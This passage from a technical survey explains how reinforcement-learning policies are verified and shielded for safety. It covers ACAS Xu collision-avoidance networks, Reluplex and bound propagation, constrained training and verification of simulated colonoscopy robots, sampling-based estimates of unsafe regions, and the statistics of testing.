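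The second test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield relied on the assumption that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the changed game, it used two units per step once the supply fell to 48. Shields that kept the old assumption failed almost every time. The self-repairing shield dropped the assumption and two of the goals for rescuing divers, but kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out. It succeeded in every test.

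The change came early enough for the submarine to survive. Rising 4 per step from the greatest depth of 92, it needs 23 steps to reach the surface, which takes 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate of 2 per step. If the faster use had begun with only 40 units left, a submarine at the bottom would have run out whatever the shield did. The method reacts only after an assumption has failed, so it can't help if the first failure is already fatal.

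It also requires a task that an engineer can describe in discrete conditions, and an agent that can wait while the repair runs. Georgescu and colleagues note that repairs may take too long for large sets of rules or frequent changes. Both the robust and the self-repairing shield also depend on correctly translating the agent's observations into states of the model. If the robot's lidar misses the pillar, either shield will look up the risk for open floor and may let the robot hit the pillar.

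## Proving properties of a network and of its flight paths: aircraft collision avoidance

The shields and the blood-bank check in the previous section list a task's states one by one. An aircraft's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so an engineer can't list them without rounding them first. To prove something about a network that takes these values directly as input, a verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Researchers have tested many methods for doing this on the same set of small networks, which advise an aircraft how to avoid another.

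### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. This produced a table of advice larger than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

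Developers fitted these networks to the table rather than training them by trial and error, so they are compressed copies of a computed policy. But like many policies from deep reinforcement learning, they take measurements as inputs and output a score for each action. They have become the standard test for tools that verify decision-making networks.

Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
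- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

Each network outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, rounded to one of nine values.

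One property, φ₃, covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" in this situation. With y₀ as the score for that advisory and y₁ to y₄ as the scores for the turns, the property is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ |θ| ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ y₀ > min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄).

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4° of straight ahead. A counterexample would be an input that meets all the conditions on the left but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

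### Searching through the cases

The networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If a verifier has determined which ReLUs are active (have positive input), the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard solvers can check the property.

A toy network with two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁, between −1 and 1, be the intruder's position to the left or right, and let x₂, between 0 and 1, be its closeness. The network computes

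h₁ = ReLU(x₂ + x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose y is the score for a turn and "clear of conflict" always scores 3.5. The network should always advise a turn, so y must stay below 3.5. An exact search goes through four cases. If both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₂. If only the first is active, y = x₂ + x₁, and if only the second is active, y = x₂ − x₁. If neither is active, y = 0. In all four cases y is at most 2, so the property holds.

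Each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex starts with values that may break the ReLU rule, such as an input of 0 with an output of 0.5, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has worked on the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each value, which can show that a ReLU must be active or must be inactive. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits often determined the states of all the others.

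Reluplex still takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", and a single ReLU can represent each clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

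### Bounding the output and splitting the input

Bound propagation gives up some precision for speed. In its simplest form, it passes an interval through the network instead of a single value. In the toy network, x₂ + x₁ lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so the bounds on y are 0 and 4. These bounds are too loose to prove that y stays below 3.5. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₁ = 1 and h₂ only when x₁ = −1.

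Splitting the range of x₁ at 0 is enough to prove the property. If x₁ is between 0 and 1, h₁ is still at most 2, but x₂ − x₁ is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is at most 1 and y is at most 3. By symmetry, y is also at most 3 when x₁ is between −1 and 0, so y is always below 3.5, as the property requires.

The computed interval contains every possible output and usually some that the network cannot produce. It proves safety only if it contains no unsafe scores. A partial overlap is inconclusive, as with the first interval, which overlapped the unsafe scores although the true maximum is 2. If the interval lies entirely within the unsafe scores, every input violates the property. The formal definition that Marzari and colleagues give for this kind of verification covers only this last case, so it omits the test for safety.

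Better tools need fewer splits because they record how each bound depends on the inputs. For an input z between −1 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 2(z + 1)/3. Applying this line to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ 2(x₂ + x₁ + 1)/3 + 2(x₂ − x₁ + 1)/3 = 4(x₂ + 1)/3.

The x₁ terms cancel, and since x₂ is at most 1, y is at most about 2.67, which proves the property without splitting the problem. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, optimizes such linear bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

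### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Several apply to many networks, and the others to one each.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: if the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| φ₂: in the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
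| φ₃, φ₄: no "clear" advisory when the intruder is close and directly ahead | 42 each | both hold for all | 11 |
| φ₅, φ₆, φ₉, φ₁₀: a specific advisory throughout one region | 1 each | all hold | 89 |
| φ₇: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | – |
| φ₈: with large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | fails | 11 |

The 35 failures of φ₂ were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, a network may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the property did not accurately state what they wanted. The failure of φ₈ was a real error because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

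Reluplex was much faster than general-purpose solvers. It answered each of eight simpler questions within 93 seconds, whereas the best of five general solvers answered only three of them within four hours each. But Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. The researchers monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so "holds" in the table is slightly weaker than a mathematical proof.

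### Where verification tools stand in 2026

Tools have improved so much that ACAS Xu is no longer a good test for comparing them. In the comparison that Marzari and colleagues published in July 2026, many tools performed similarly on φ₁. They differed more on policies for other tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, where bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

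Developers compare their tools in a yearly competition. The latest edition ranked 13 tools on 30 sets of problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets for the previous year. ACAS Xu is still included, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network on average for φ₃. Another set of problems contains older networks, including those of ACAS Xu, rewritten to compute the same function but be harder to verify.

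α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. A proof from any verifier is only as reliable as the verifier's own code, whoever wrote it, and the competition therefore penalizes errors heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150.

A false report of a violation is easier to detect than a false proof, because the organizers can run the network on the reported counterexample. In earlier years they allowed small deviations from the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues no longer accept a counterexample outside the stated input limits, and one that breaks the property only within rounding error can't overturn another tool's proof. The organizers can detect a false proof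 only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or if the answer is known in advance. For this reason, two sets of problems consist of artificial networks, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

### Following the aircraft through time

All of these results concern single decisions. Verifying a whole flight requires combining the network with equations for the motion of the two aircraft. A forward analysis starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. It computes which advisories the network could give anywhere in this set and where the aircraft could be one second later, then repeats this with the resulting set. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period analyzed.

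The sets soon become too large. Suppose the network advises a left turn in one part of the set and a right turn in the rest. The verifier can follow the two parts separately, but if this happens every second, it has more than a thousand sets after ten seconds. Or it can enclose both parts in one simple shape, which also contains positions that neither turn leads to. The network may give other advisories at these positions, and following them makes the next set even larger. If each step made the set just 5% too wide, it would be almost 19 times too wide after a minute. Marzari and colleagues point out that verifiers limit this growth by splitting the sets, which takes computing time.

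Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid much of the problem by working backwards from collisions. They also round the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. Within one grid cell, the network always gives the same advisory, so the verifier only has to run it once there and needs no bounds on its output. The method has four steps:

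1. Divide all near collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation, into small sets.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every grid cell in that earlier set, and keep only those where it gives the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cells remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 km), where the system is inactive.

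If no cells remain for any starting set, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay this encounter without rounding. If the original system avoids the near collision, they make the grid finer and repeat the search. They prove that this process eventually either finds a real failure of the original system or shows that some rounded version is safe.

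The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A failure under these nearly ideal conditions cannot be attributed to sensor noise or slow pilots.

### Encounters that end in a near collision

A coarse grid gave 1,267,200 starting sets. The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was also unsafe in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four of these encounters in detail.

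| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from the side | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft |
| Fast aircraft, changing altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 s | under 500 ft |

In the first encounter, the network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still nearly collide. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. However, the published positions and speeds imply that a strong right turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft roughly 4,000 feet apart, so the network could have avoided this near collision without a longer range.

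The second encounter is more worrying because the system causes it. If the aircraft had kept its course, the intruder would have passed at a distance of about 4,200 feet. Instead, the network advises a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning for almost a minute, until it is back in the intruder's path.

In the first three encounters, the intruder flies at about the speed of sound or faster. Such speeds are rare, but the developers trained the networks for them. The fourth encounter involves ordinary speeds of about 120 and 430 km/h. Shortly before it ends, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision.

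They analysed only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original table has the same faults. The results also apply to an early prototype and can't be transferred to later versions of ACAS Xu.

Random simulation would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at constant altitude difference and found about one near collision in 88,000. In these near collisions, the aircraft flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. The aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in them, but the backward search found a near collision in which it flew at 882. When the altitude difference was changing, only about one simulated encounter in 21 million ended in a near collision.

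Developers usually judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces near collisions across many simulated encounters. A system that does well on this measure can still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the second encounter.

The method also proves that the rounded system is safe for all intruder speeds and directions within the operating range when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. It covers the original networks only if engineers add the same rounding to the real system. It checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can get more than 2,000 feet closer in that time, so the proof does not strictly exclude a near collision between checks.

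An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, took 227 processor hours for one fixed pair of speeds. Bak and Tran analyzed larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor hours. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors and delayed reactions, which their analysis leaves out.

### Why correct decisions don't add up to a safe flight

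φ₃ holds for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but it guarantees very little about collisions. The aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they have less than a second left. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet to the side. If they are already at the same altitude, the required advisory comes far too late.

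The first encounter in Bak and Tran's table shows the same problem over a whole flight. Once the intruder is within range, the network advises a turn every second until the end. A property that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is on a collision course would hold for every one of these decisions. But checking each advisory separately cannot establish whether the turns together take the aircraft out of the intruder's path. In the second encounter, none of the ten properties applies at any moment, because each covers only a small range of situations.

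Checks of single steps can prove that a whole flight is safe if they include the aircraft's motion. An engineer needs a set of states that contains every starting state and no collisions, and must prove that the system never leaves it. For this, it is enough to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the set one second later. The same argument applies to each following second, so this single-step proof covers flights of any length.

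Such a set is hard to find. Researchers can train a second network, called a safety certificate, to describe it, and then verify the certificate. The 2026 competition includes problems of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion in one network, so that ordinary verifiers can check it. Marzari and colleagues note that using a certificate moves the work of verification to the certificate without removing it.

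### What remains hard

The memory of ACAS Xu is just the previous advisory, which has five possible values, so a verifier can check each one. A recurrent policy may have a much larger memory, such as the Sokoban agent's, which contains more than 6,000 numbers. Only some combinations of these numbers can arise in play, and nobody has a practical way to describe exactly which ones. If a verifier allows impossible combinations, it may report failures that can never happen. Marzari and colleagues regard this as one of the main open problems, because existing methods usually follow the memory only for a fixed number of steps.

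Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose another difficulty. They multiply values that both depend on the input, so fixing which ReLUs are active no longer makes the network linear. The competition's vision transformers are therefore tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Tools have to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each colour value in an image changes by at most one step out of 255. The competition also includes a conventional image network with 138 million parameters, though in some of its questions only a single pixel can change.

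A safety proof for one learning agent can fail when other learning agents are present. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, but an intruder with its own collision avoidance system would turn as well. Two systems that are each safe against a straight-flying intruder might turn into each other's path. If each agent acts on its own observations, a verifier can check the agents separately, which takes much less computation than checking them together. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks guarantee that the whole group is safe.

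A piloted intruder is hard to model because the pilot's intentions are unknown, even though the equations of flight are well known. If the model allows the intruder to make any manoeuvre, no collision avoidance system can be proved safe, because a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision can usually succeed. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour from the model, and the proof does not cover an intruder that behaves in those ways.

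## Training under a constraint, then keeping only verified policies: colonoscopy navigation

The verifiers in the previous section find faults in finished networks but don't repair them. A developer whose policy fails a check can train many more policies and keep only those that pass. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) did this for a simulated robot that travels through the colon. They trained policies under an explicit limit on contact with the colon wall, then ran a verifier on hundreds of them.

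### A camera image in sixteen numbers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's colon to look for cancer. The tube stretches the tissue painfully and can tear the colon wall. Robotic endoscopes are less painful, but steering them by hand takes a lot of training. Automatic steering usually heads for the darkest part of the image, because that is normally the deepest. At a sharp bend, this rule steers the endoscope towards the inner wall until the wall blocks the camera.

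Corsi and colleagues let an agent learn for itself how to steer an endoscope. They simulated the endoscope's tip as a capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, inside soft colon models derived from CT scans. The capsule moves forward at a constant 3 mm per second, and at each step the agent turns it up, down, left or right, or chooses "centre" to stop turning. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the end of the colon and loses 0.01 for touching the wall. At every other step, it loses an amount proportional to the remaining distance.

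The researchers divide each camera image into a 4 × 4 grid and give the policy only the average brightness of each square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bright squares usually mean that the wall is close and reflecting the endoscope's light. The network has only 16 inputs, which keeps verification computationally manageable, and 5 outputs, one for each action.

Averaging removes the detail within each square. If half of a square shows bright wall at 1.0 and the other half shows a dark opening at 0.2, the policy receives 0.6, the same value as for a uniformly grey square.

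### A limit on contact with the wall

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to the usual reward. In this study, the cost is 1 for every step in which the capsule touches the wall and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit, here 500.

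The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate limit by charging the agent for exceeding it:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multiplier to decrease it. (The paper prints these two the other way round, which would mean minimizing the reward.) In the simplest version, the multiplier changes after each round of training by

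λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

For example, the robot from the first section can take a shortcut, which returns 5.8 points on average but ends in a collision on one trip in twenty, or a safe detour, which returns 4.3. Suppose the engineer limits collisions to 2% of trips. With λ at 0, the robot takes the shortcut, so its collision rate is 0.03 above the limit. If η is 100, λ rises by 3 per round. Once λ exceeds about 30.5, the penalty of 0.05λ makes the shortcut worse than the detour, and the robot switches. Its collision rate is now 0.02 below the limit, so λ falls by 2 per round until the robot switches back. In the long run, it takes the shortcut in two rounds out of five.

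The engineer didn't have to guess a penalty, but the robot still hits the pillar once in fifty trips, which is exactly what the limit allows. A limit on average cost also permits very uneven behaviour. An endoscope that touches nothing in nine procedures and presses against the wall for 5,000 steps in the tenth has an average cost of 500. The cost doesn't measure force either, so a light touch counts as much as a push that tears the tissue.

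In his doctoral thesis at Verona, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) defends such loose limits. He argues that numerical training can't realistically produce a policy that never breaks a rule, so developers should treat the rules as soft constraints during training and check the hard ones before deployment. For example, a racing car should usually follow the ideal line but may leave it to overtake, which makes this a soft constraint, while never hitting an obstacle is a hard one. He also finds a limit easier to choose than a penalty because its meaning is direct, such as the share of steps on which the agent may break a rule.

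Corsi is more sceptical of using hard-coded shields during training because, he says, they restrict exploration and can make agents too cautious to act. That depends on the task, since on the frozen lake described earlier it was the agents without a shield that stayed near the start.

### Four forbidden turns

For the hard constraints, Corsi and colleagues wrote four properties, one for each direction. If the wall is close on one side, the endoscope must not turn towards it. For the upper wall, the property is

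xᵢ ∈ [0.8, 1] for the squares along the top ∧ xᵢ ∈ [0, 0.6] for all others ⇒ action ≠ up.

They gave the negation to the verifier VeriNet, which searches for a grid of 16 values that meets the conditions on the left and still makes the network choose "up".

None of the four properties applies if any square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, or if the wall is bright on two sides at once, as it might be in a tight bend. The researchers also chose to forbid only the worst turn, to leave the agent free to find its own strategy, so a policy that always went straight ahead would satisfy all four.

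Like φ₃ for aircraft, these properties each apply to a single decision. At the published speeds, the capsule travels about 3 mm for every degree it turns. A policy that starts turning away only when the wall already fills the top of the image could satisfy the property at every step and still hit the wall.

### Three policies out of 300

The researchers trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points on the hardest of four colon models. They compared PPO, the standard algorithm from the Atari tests, with L-PPO, its Lagrangian version. For each method, they verified the 300 policies that reached the end most reliably with the fewest collisions.

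By ordinary standards, both methods were excellent. They reached the end of every colon model in every trial. The constraint didn't make the routes longer either, since L-PPO took a shorter path than PPO in three of the four colons. The verifier's results looked very different:

| Method | Fail "not up" | Fail "not down" | Fail "not left" | Fail "not right" | Pass all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
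| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| L-PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

Every PPO policy could steer upward into a bright upper wall. Corsi and colleagues suspect that the agents rarely encountered this situation in training and so had little chance to learn from it.

The constraint reduced the total number of failures by 20%, but it made almost no difference for right turns. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from discarding 297 policies. If the four properties were independent, about ten L-PPO policies would have passed all of them. Only three did, which may mean that policies that avoid one bad turn are more prone to another.

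Selecting policies from a large pool is risky when the test is short, because some flawed policies will pass by luck, as the humanoid agents in the first section did. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in the stated range, regardless of how many other candidates failed. But it applies only to the four properties, and the three policies that passed may be no better than the rest in situations those properties don't cover.

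One counterexample shows how abruptly a policy can change its action. Two grids both showed a bright upper wall and differed by 0.18 in a single square, but the same PPO policy acted safely on one and turned upward, toward the wall, on the other. The researchers call this difference insignificant, which slightly understates a change of almost a fifth of the brightness scale, but it still shouldn't affect whether the endoscope turns into a wall.

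A solver can also construct grids that no camera would produce. To see whether the failures occurred in practice, the researchers marked where one PPO policy broke the properties during navigation. Many of these violations were at sharp bends, so at least some of the failures were real.

### When every candidate fails

Selection works only if at least one policy passes. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and found none that was safe for all inputs. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent must cross a plane to a target without hitting obstacles. The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In later runs, their collision rates were between 0.2% and 0.6%, too low to show up reliably in 100 trials.

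A developer in this position needs to know how many inputs are unsafe and where they are. A yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a network that fails a property on a tiny cluster of inputs from one that fails it on half of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of inputs that break a property divided by the number of inputs it covers.

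To count the unsafe inputs exactly, a program splits the input space into boxes. A verifier checks whether each box contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If a box contains only one kind, it is finished. Otherwise, the program cuts it in half and repeats both checks. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, the count was 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7%.

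The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of the endoscope's 16 brightness values in half gives 65,536 boxes, and splitting each half again gives about 4.3 billion. The verifier may also have to solve an NP-complete problem for each box. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

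### Estimating the regions by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the verifier's checks with random samples. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws n inputs from a box and runs the network on each. It labels the box safe if all the results are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the process on each piece, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

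Suppose less than a fraction R of a box is safe. The chance that n random samples are all safe is then below Rⁿ. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of one box is safe, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.995),

or about 1,380 samples. Each additional box is another chance to be wrong, so the researchers used 3,500 samples per box, which is enough for 10,000 boxes at the same overall confidence.

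On two small networks with two inputs each, the exact count took more than three hours per network, while ε-ProVe took less than half a second. Its estimates of the safe share were within one percentage point of the exact values. One of the 35 ACAS Xu networks that fail property φ₂ is still safe on about 99.25% of inputs, according to random sampling, and ε-ProVe located regions covering 97.47% of the inputs in 27 seconds.

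The violation rate treats all inputs as equally likely, but an agent encounters some often and others never. A rate of 0.75% therefore does not mean that the aircraft makes a mistake in 0.75% of encounters. Similarly, most random grids of 16 brightness values look nothing like a colon. An agent could have a low violation rate and still fail often if the few unsafe inputs occur at every bend in the colon.

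ε-ProVe can also return thousands of small boxes, which are hard for people to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with RF-ProVe. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to predict where the network gives a chosen output. Each branch of a tree describes a box. RF-ProVe keeps a box only if it contains enough samples and all of them give that output, and draws new samples where there are too few. Without this second check, the error in a formation-flying task was 3.43% instead of 0.3%.

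The table compares these methods with an exact method and with PREMAP, which guarantees that every box it returns is correct. The first task uses networks from VCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that handles vertical maneuvers.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Region covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
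| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation flying | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes the regions in these tests as unsafe, but the VCAS region is where the first of nine advisories scores highest, which isn't dangerous in itself. The speed comparison is still valid, though RF-ProVe is not always the fastest. In the cart-pole and spacecraft-landing tests, it took two to five times as long as ε-ProVe but returned far fewer boxes.

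### Turning the shield on only where it is needed

Corsi, Amir and colleagues map the safe inputs and leave the shield on everywhere else, so a gap in the map adds computing time but does not reduce safety. A shield that switched on only inside the known unsafe boxes would miss any danger outside them.

The shields for the frozen lake and the highway look up their answers in a table. In Particle World, the inputs are continuous, so the shield has to evaluate logical formulas before every action. With the shield always on, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The researchers reduced this cost in four steps:

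1. ε-ProVe divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that may be unsafe.
2. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, tries to prove each box in the first group safe. Any box with a counterexample moves to the second group.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. This may include some safe inputs but never drops an unsafe one.
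4. While the agent runs, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of these boxes.

In Particle World, the shield was now active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. This is still slow, partly because the researchers gave the shield 1,000 formulas to check. In the second task, a robot crosses an unknown area using only its own sensors. The overhead there was smaller to begin with, and computing time fell from 4.4 to 4.8 times the normal amount down to 1.5 to 3.6 times.

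The proofs in step 2 took about two hours per policy in Particle World. For the robot, the researchers skipped them to save time, so the decision to turn off the robot's shield relies only on ε-ProVe's samples. Up to 0.5% of a box that ε-ProVe labels safe may be unsafe. The robot results show that the method saves time, but they don't come with the full guarantee.

### Practising where the agent fails

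Developers can also use a map of unsafe inputs to retrain the agent, as Marzari and colleagues suggest for future work in their 2023 paper on ε-ProVe. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) tests a related idea without a verifier. When the agent breaks a rule during training, the method marks a small area around the state where this happened and merges it with similar areas. Some later episodes then start in one of these areas, and the share of such episodes shrinks as training continues.

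This gives the agent more practice in situations it would otherwise rarely encounter, such as the bright upper wall that all 300 PPO policies handled badly. But an agent can mark only the mistakes it has already made, while a verifier can find unsafe inputs that never came up in training. Retraining also changes the whole network, so a developer would have to repeat every proof.

### From the colon to open water

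The Verona group has since used unsafe regions to build a safety layer for robot navigation that works with any policy (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*). A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. Before each action, the layer checks whether the agent would leave the safe set and, if so, changes the action just enough to keep it inside. The safe set excludes the map's unsafe regions and any obstacles the sensors detect along the way.

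Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, report tests of this layer on a simulated aquatic drone that monitors water quality:

| Training | Collisions without layer | Collisions with layer | Success without layer | Success with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.22% | 0% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
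| PPO with a collision penalty | 0.007% | 0% | 89.7% | 96.7% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.001% | 0% | 84.0% | 94.0% |

The layer made a large difference only for ordinary PPO, because the penalty and the Lagrangian method had each already removed almost all collisions. The differences in success are less certain, because PPO's results varied by about ten percentage points between runs. The zeros were measured rather than proved, since the map comes from random samples and the layer depends on an accurate model of how the drone moves.

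The simulator for the colonoscopy policies had no fluids or polyps and only one kind of lighting, which is a further obstacle to guiding a real endoscope with them. Fluids, polyps or different lighting could change the brightness of the image without changing the distance to the wall. If a wall reflected less light, its brightness could fall below the 0.8 threshold, and even the three verified policies could then turn towards it. Corsi and colleagues planned to study these effects and run experiments on a real robot.

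## Searching for failures: trained opponents against Go programs

A verifier found unsafe inputs for the Particle World agents that 100 random trials had missed. But many agents are too large for a verifier, or act in a world that nobody can describe with equations, so their developers have to rely on tests.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

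(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below about 3%, and after 1,000 clean runs, below about 0.3%. One failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The Particle World agents' later collision rates were at most 0.6%, well within the 3% bound. An agent that collides in 0.4% of runs has a 67% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

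When accidents are rare, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident, and start again whenever it retrained the policy.

The formula also applies only to independent runs. If a tester drives each of 100 tracks ten times, and the shape of the track determines whether the car crashes, the 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. A deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator repeats the same run every time it starts from the same state.

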